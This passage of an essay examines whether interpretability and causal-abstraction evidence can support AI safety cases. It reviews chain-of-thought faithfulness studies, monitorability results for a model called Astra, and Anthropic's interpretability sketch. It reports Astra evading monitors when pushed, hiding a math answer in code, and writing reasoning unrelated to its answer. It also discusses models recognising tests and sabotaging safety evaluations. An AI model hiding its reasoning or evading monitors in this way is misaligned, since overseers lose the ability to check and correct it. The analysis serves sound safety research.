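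On logical deduction, Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6, but Gemma-2-9B had a score of −52.5 while getting 99% of the problems right. Corrupting Gemma's reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by about half. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning is a justification written after the fact. But the corrupted text did have an effect, although not the one its meaning predicts. Gemma's result therefore counts against the claim that the answer follows the meaning of the reasoning, but doesn't show that the answer doesn't depend on the text.

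### One model, two very different scores

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each model with and without written reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they replaced the activations at the reasoning's tokens with activations from the run without it, one layer at a time. They then did the same at an equal number of random tokens elsewhere. If the first replacement lowers the log probability of the answer by d and the control lowers it by e, their mediation score for that layer is

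(d − e) / (d + e),

or 0 if this is negative or if both drops are tiny. With drops of 3 and 1, for example, the score is 0.5.

Average scores were low on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820, the larger but less specialised phi-4 scored 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000, although its answers followed 76.9% of the activation swaps in the experiment with invented names. The order of the two smaller Qwen models is also reversed here, since Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.0555.

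Both results could be right, because a model may know the answer to a general-knowledge question before it starts writing but can't know who Dorp's mentor is. When Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested school arithmetic, problems that needed more intermediate calculation also tended to have higher scores. A claim about stated reasoning should therefore specify the tasks it covers as carefully as the refusal claim specifies its requests.

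A low score is also weak evidence that a model bypasses its reasoning. The researchers warn that the model may read the reasoning in an early layer and move what it needs to other tokens, so that replacing the activations at the reasoning's tokens in later layers has no effect. Averaging over all layers then hides the few where the reasoning matters. The data may also contain an error, because the rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column. The plotted results for individual models cover only 20 questions each.

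### Shared concepts are not a shared route

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the concepts a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses after writing its reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts in the activations where the model gives its answer. They then removed the concepts both runs shared and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The experiment covered five models and four sets of questions.

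Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability much more than removing an equal number of other concepts chosen at random. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of this drop, since above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median drop from 50% to only about 54%. Some concepts that mattered also never appeared in the written reasoning. So finding the same concepts in both runs doesn't show that they drive the answer.

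The main test removes concepts from the *direct* run, which contains no written reasoning. A large drop shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model has reasoned, but not that the reasoning put them there. The test also uses only questions where the direct and reasoned answers agree, and on these the model is most likely to have a direct route to the same answer. Removing the concepts from the run with reasoning caused similar drops, but this doesn't show whether the concepts came from the written reasoning or straight from the question.

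### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Developers often care less about the causal route than about *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from the available evidence, such as the stated reasoning. A model can have either property without the other. For example, if a model writes "the hint suggests B" and then takes B straight from the prompt, it is easy to monitor even though its reasoning isn't the causal route. The causal claim does hold when a hint slants the stated reasoning and that reasoning leads the model to B, but a monitor may never detect the hint.

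OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer or which steps Astra had used to solve a problem.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed for longer reasoning but didn't close everywhere. On health questions involving a patient's opinion, changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds. The prompt may have changed the answers directly, or it may have slanted the reasoning, which Astra then followed. The monitoring score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

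Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than they had with Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers cited the hint or other intervention more often.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its own reasoning. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it complied with such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to think about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer, so the meaning of its stated reasoning did not produce that answer.

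OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when the company pushed it to. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was deeply worried by the trend because monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

### Is it enough that hard tasks require reasoning?

A common reply is that monitoring doesn't need the full causal claim. If a model can't do a task without writing anything down, it has to do at least some of the work in its written reasoning, where a monitor can look for it. On this view, the model's ability to name an official while writing about a mug wouldn't matter, because a dangerous plan would take far more thought.

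In the monitoring argument, written reasoning is "necessary" if the model can't do the task without *some* of it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a stronger condition, the necessity of a single step, which holds if the correct answer requires that step.

OpenAI tested this by giving Astra a programming job and a secret mathematics problem, and asking it to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them while doing the programming job, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected the extra mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't carry out complex harmful reasoning unnoticed, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

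The result is encouraging, but the monitor had instructions to look for an irrelevant mathematics task. A real monitor may not know what kind of hidden work to expect. A model that fails to hide one kind of reasoning may also still be able to hide another.

A more basic objection is that harmful influences may not need much reasoning. Suppose the dosage assistant can't find the right weight band for a difficult patient without a page of calculation. Its reasoning is necessary, and a monitor can check every line of it. But doubling a number takes no written work, so the assistant can still double the dose at the end because the patient is paying privately. Showing that the reasoning is necessary for the right answer therefore doesn't rule out that details in the question change the answer after the reasoning is done.

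Necessary reasoning may also be hard for a monitor to read, because it only has to be useful to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the system card, found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning. People could still generally understand what it wrote.

The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The institute, which expresses a problem's difficulty as a length of time, found that Astra had a 50% success rate on 30.9-minute competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

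The argument from necessity therefore supports a narrower claim, that harmful work beyond a certain difficulty will leave evidence in the text. A developer can estimate that difficulty by testing what the model can do without written reasoning. But the tests have to include the kind of work that would be dangerous, not just mathematics, and the developer has to repeat them for every new model. If the institute's figures are right, an estimate based on Sol would have been too low for Astra by a factor of more than eight.

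## Using such a claim in a safety case

Suppose a developer has good evidence that a new model's refusals depend only on harmfulness. That evidence describes how the model decides, but the people who approve its release need to know whether a chatbot built on it will be safe enough when millions of people use it. The safety case has to argue from the evidence to an answer to that question.

Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the structure that most recent ones share:

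- A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. The top claim usually says that the system is acceptably safe, and sub-claims support it.
- *Evidence* is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results.
- An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence or the sub-claims to a claim.

A *defeater* is a reason why that reasoning might fail. For example, an IIA of 99.5% doesn't establish the refusal claim if harm and alarming wording always coincided in the test prompts.

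An abstraction claim therefore belongs in the middle of a safety case, where interchange scores are evidence for it and it supports a larger claim. Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases.

### An argument built on the refusal claim

Suppose the top claim is that this release can run as a public text chatbot for the next six months without an unacceptable risk that it helps someone cause serious harm. This section uses the version of the refusal claim about the model's own estimate of harmfulness, because that version shows most clearly what else the argument needs.

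| Premise | Possible evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal depends only on the model's estimate of harmfulness. | Interchange and remainder tests on new requests | The variable that the tester found also carries alarming wording. |
| 2. The estimate is correct. | Comparison with labels that people assigned beforehand | The model takes a poison recipe for chemistry homework. |
| 3. A chatbot that refused exactly the harmful requests would be safe. | A study of how people could misuse its answers | Someone splits a harmful project into harmless questions. |
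| 4. The test requests cover what users will send. | Samples of real traffic, and attacks by outsiders | A new jailbreak spreads after the release. |
| 5. The tested weights are the deployed weights. | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files | An update replaces the tested version. |
| 6. The setting is the same. | A record of the system prompt, tools and length limits | The developer gives the chatbot tools. |
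| 7. The failures that the test allows are tolerable. | Traffic figures and tests of other safeguards | A tiny failure rate still produces many failures. |

Suppose the tests show that refusal departs from the estimate in at most 1 in 20,000 requests, and that the estimate is wrong in at most 1 in 20,000. The model can grant a harmful request only if at least one of these happens, so it does so in at most 1 in 10,000 requests. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, each requires about 74,000 tests without a failure. Premises 4 to 6 extend the result from the tests to real use, and premises 3 and 7 support the step from "rarely grants harmful requests" to "acceptably safe".

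Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it isn't about the network. Someone who wants to steal from an elderly relative could ask how powers of attorney work, how banks check signatures and when statements arrive in the post. Each question is harmless by itself, so the high-level model answers all three. The more accurately that model describes the network, the more confident we can be that the network will answer them too.

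Premise 2 can fail often. Of the harmful requests that Qwen2 granted in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the classifier grouped nearly half with the harmless ones. If the classifier read the estimate correctly, refusal ignoring the estimate did not cause those failures, so a perfect result for premise 1 would not have prevented them.

The developer can check premise 5 in seconds, but a customer often can't. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice, so customers can't freeze the version that passed the tests. The hospital from the earlier examples would need a contract that keeps the model version fixed, or a rule that any update reopens the safety case.

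Premise 6 can't be taken for granted, because models refused much less often when Rodríguez and colleagues gave them tools. Task length also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited access.

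### What passes from the high-level model to the network

The safety case assumes that if the high-level model has a reassuring property, the network has it too. The definitions of exact and approximate abstraction determine how far this is true.

Suppose the abstraction is exact. Let S be a set of acceptable high-level states, such as all those where the chatbot refuses if the request is harmful. If the high-level model stays in S after every permitted intervention, including the empty one, then by the two-routes equation the network's translated state is also in S. So any property that we can express with the high-level variables, and that holds for the high-level model, also holds for the network's translated state under the inputs and interventions that the claim covers.

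Properties that the high-level variables can't express don't carry over to the low-level model. In the high-level model, the chatbot answers a harmless request, but no variable represents whether the answer is accurate or gives away someone's address. If the output variable records only the text, an agent could decline a request in words, make a tool call that carries it out, and still count as having refused.

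In an approximate abstraction, "never" turns into "rarely". If the network and the high-level model disagree on a share ε of ordinary requests, then

Pr[the network does something unacceptable] ≤ Pr[the high-level model does] + ε.

Here is how some properties of a high-level model fare:

| The high-level model... | Exact abstraction | 99% agreement on ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| never grants a harmful request | The network never does either. | The network does so in at most 1% of requests. |
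| refuses 3% of requests | The network refuses 3%. | The network refuses between 2% and 4%. |
| responds the same way to every persona | So does the network. | Changing the persona can change the response in up to 2% of pairs, if agreement is 99% for each persona. |
| never gives more than 400 mg | Nor does the network. | The network's dose has no upper limit. |
| contains no variable for a goal | The network may still contain one, but it can't affect the outputs if the claim also covers interventions on the remainder. | The network may contain one, and it may affect some outputs. |

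To limit the dose, the developer would need an upper bound on the error. If that bound is 50 mg, the network's dose is never more than 450 mg. An error bound doesn't help with refusal, since a yes-or-no variable can't be slightly wrong.

The last column also assumes that the tester measured agreement on ordinary runs, but in most runs of an interchange test the tester has changed something. If ordinary runs make up a tenth of the test, overall agreement could be 99% even with failures on 10% of the ordinary runs. If the test includes no ordinary runs, the score alone doesn't bound the chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

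### A thousand failures a day

If the chatbot receives ten million requests a day, a bound of 1 in 10,000 permits 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the safety case has to justify the limit itself in premise 7.

To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would have to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10 million. That takes about 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many requests as the chatbot receives in three days, and someone would have to label each test.

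The bound is even weaker for harmful requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a day. All 1,000 permitted failures could be among them, so a chatbot that grants 10% of harmful requests can meet the bound. At the refusal rates Rodríguez and colleagues measured, Llama-3.1-8B would grant about 590 harmful requests a day in conversation, well within the bound, but about 9,040 when told to use a tool.

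The developer should therefore bound the failure rate among harmful requests alone. A limit of 1 in 10,000 harmful requests permits one failure a day. Showing that the system meets this limit takes about 30,000 harmful test requests without a failure, a thousandth as many tests as before for the same daily limit. The developer would still have to know roughly how many requests are harmful, and the test requests would have to resemble the real ones.

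Determined users make this harder because they can rephrase a request until it works, then publish the version that did. The chatbot then receives more of the requests on which it fails, and the failure rate that the developer measured beforehand no longer applies.

Other safeguards can reduce the total. A filter that catches 99% of harmful answers would cut 1,000 failures to 10, provided it works as well on the answers that get past refusal as on others. But a request that passes for chemistry homework may also lead to an answer that the filter misses. If the filter misses half of these answers, 500 failures remain.

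Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions in one task, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one such mistake if the mistakes are independent.

### How sure the developer can be

Even a perfect statistical bound leaves the other premises in doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how such doubts combine in a fragment of an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

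The refusal argument also has seven premises. If the developer were 95% confident in each, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the top claim would be about 70%. Confidence in the top claim also can't be higher than confidence in the least certain premise. A developer who is only 80% sure that the test requests cover real use can't be more than 80% sure of the top claim, however many interchange tests support premise 1.

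These percentages differ from the 95% attached to a statistical interval, which accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the labels were wrong or that the alignment map found a different variable. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability inside a claim ("at most 1 in 10,000") from the confidence that the argument supports the claim. A developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim, or make a stronger claim with less confidence. For example, "The chatbot never helps with serious harm" is a stronger claim than "it does so in at most 1 in 10,000 requests", and deserves less confidence on the same evidence.

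It is hard to say where the confidence figures should come from. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI. They suggest asking several language models to act as an expert panel, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. The estimates can still be wrong, and Barrett and colleagues present the method as something to investigate further.

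Their other suggestions are easier to adopt. One is to bring in outsiders whose job is to find defeaters. For the refusal argument, the developer could publish the claim and invite people to find two equally harmful requests that get different responses. Another is to support the same claim with several arguments. Two arguments that each leave a 20% doubt would together leave 4% if the doubts were independent, which they wouldn't be if both arguments relied on the same labellers or prompts.

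### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

In a 2024 post, Anthropic sketched how a developer might justify deploying a model that is capable of undermining its own safety tests. All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary. The version that relies on interpretability goes roughly like this:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find features in every layer, and pick out those related to sabotage, such as deception or an intent to carry out a harmful plan.
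2. Monitor these features while the model is in use, and end the session if one of the most worrying ones activates.
3. Run the safety evaluations twice. Steer the model to treat the situation as a test in one run and as unmonitored use in the other, and check that its behaviour doesn't change.
4. Take three models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Check that some of the worrying features activate every time they do so, and that switching these features off prevents the misbehaviour.
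5. Have one team plant misbehaviour in further models, and see whether another team catches it with the same methods.

The sketch doesn't include the claim that the features correctly describe the model's computations. Anthropic thought that claim would be hard to demonstrate, but that weaker claims about features or circuits might still strengthen a safety case.

I think the sketch relies on more than it seems to, because its monitoring works only if all seriously harmful reasoning activates the worrying features, as the post states. This is an exclusivity claim with those features as the named variables. Success on a few planted examples supports it only to the extent that real misbehaviour would use the same features. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that the autoencoders miss some features altogether.

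Another limitation is that a feature for harmful plans will probably also activate when the language model writes about a villain in a novel. Anthropic suggests that whether a feature is dangerous may depend on the circuit it takes part in. A high-level causal model could make that dependence explicit, with one variable for the plan, another for whether the text is fiction, and a rule for when the plan affects what the language model does. The tester could then run interchange interventions on each variable separately.

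In the sketch, the developer also never uses the features in training, because the model might otherwise learn to avoid activating them. The refusal argument should include the same precaution, because a developer who trains a model to score well on the harmfulness variable can no longer treat the model's score on that variable as independent evidence.

Anthropic judged that none of the sketches in the post fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

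### Simplifications that are true enough

A sound safety case can still fail to inform the person who relies on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that developers now work too fast for careful scrutiny, and that AI-written documents can look coherent when nobody understands them. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they sufficiently understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making.

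Part of the method suits abstraction claims particularly well. It requires someone to find each *felicitous falsehood* in the safety case and justify that it is "true enough" for the decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses this term for a simplification that isn't literally true but reveals something important.

The high-level model of refusal treats harmfulness as a yes-or-no matter, a simplification that brings out the structure of the decision. Whether this simplification is accurate enough depends on the requests. It may be adequate for a chatbot that handles clear-cut cases, but it isn't adequate for one that accepts images if a blank image lowers the threshold at which the chatbot refuses.

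The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they *don't* grasp, with a note on whether the decision depends on it. For the refusal argument, two entries might be:

| Item | How well do I grasp it? | Does my decision depend on grasping it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rotation that locates the harmfulness variable | Its role only | No, only on how well it predicts new interventions | Record the gap |
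| What the unmapped remainder does | Partially | Yes | Find out, rely on someone else's understanding and say why, or don't decide |

Decision-makers should be able to show that they understand the rest by reasoning through the argument, explaining it, predicting how it would change in a new situation, challenging it and revising it. A small causal model makes prediction easier. An executive who understands the refusal model can predict what should happen if a harmless request contains the word "bomb", then watch someone test the prediction.

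Barrett and colleagues also suggest looking for defeaters by asking whether a case seems coherent only because someone has narrowed the boundary of the system. Abstraction claims are prone to this problem because testers often respond to a failed claim by restricting it to the prompts where it works. The restriction is misleading unless the deployed chatbot rejects all other prompts.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. The researchers tried it on a role-played decision at a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI extinction risk. They designed tests of understanding but didn't find out whether the tests work. They did notice that frontier developers don't supply safety cases for their models that customers such as the hospital could build on.

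### What developers rely on now

No developer appears to have published a safety case that rests on a causal abstraction claim. OpenAI discussed safety cases in a September 2026 post, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training and rely mainly on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

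The main headings listed in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include reviews of training data, alignment evaluations, tracking whether models recognise tests, and approval by senior leaders, but no claim about the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. Thezvi thinks fully implementing these measures would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

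OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its process by November. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that no single safeguard has to be perfect. During research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The post gives monitorability an important role, as does OpenAI's later proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the model, not on the causal route to its answers.

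Evidence about model internals appears in developers' documents in a supporting role. The clearest example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that suppressing representations of being tested raised misaligned behaviour in one evaluation from 0% to about 8%. This causal experiment tested whether one variable had an effect, not whether a complete high-level model described the network. Anthropic used the result as a defeater, to question a reassuring score.

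More such evidence may follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs and publish their findings. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, to help with debugging and alignment, so this isn't yet a plan to certify anything.

### Can interpretability carry the argument?

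When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane swapped a stated reasoning step in Qwen3-4B, they correctly predicted the new answer about three times in four. Lee and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks aren't interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. They conclude that a safety argument can't fully rely on understanding the components. Sceptics still have grounds for doubt, because a mechanism that accounts for three answers in four is weak support for a bound of 1 in 10,000, and Buck Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation beyond toy scale.

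A more practical objection is that the developer can measure the central number in the refusal argument without interpretability. To bound how often the chatbot grants harmful requests, the developer can send it 30,000 of them and count how many it grants. This single measurement replaces premises 1 and 2 and requires no alignment map. If the only goal is a failure rate on requests like those in the test, an abstraction claim adds assumptions that could be wrong and has no benefit.

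Its supporters have to show that it helps with something else, most plausibly premise 4. Suppose the developer has thousands of harmless requests in Icelandic but hardly any harmful ones. A tester can copy the value of the harmfulness variable from a run on a harmful English request into runs on the Icelandic requests. If the model fails to refuse, the developer has found a weakness that they couldn't have found with the available prompts alone. If it refuses every time, it should also refuse a harmful Icelandic request, provided it recognises the harm. The developer then only has to check that the model recognises harm, which is less work than checking refusal in every combination of language, wording and persona.

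The other argument in favour is that some models recognise tests. More prompts of the same kind won't reveal what such a model does when it believes nobody is testing it, but changing that belief inside the network might. Anthropic included a steering step in its sketch for this reason, but cautioned that steering may produce activations so unusual that the model notices or behaves abnormally.

The audits for planted goals give mixed evidence about how much access auditors need. Access to the weights and training data seemed decisive in the original audit, but the best tools in AuditBench needed only prompts and replies.

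A failed abstraction test is easier to use than a successful one. If swapping everything except harmfulness between two equally harmful requests turns a refusal into an answer, and the activations after the swap look normal, the developer has a specific defeater to investigate before release. A passed test supports the top claim only in combination with all the other premises. For now, a developer would do better to base the claimed failure rate on behavioural tests and use abstraction tests to look for situations in which that rate would no longer hold.
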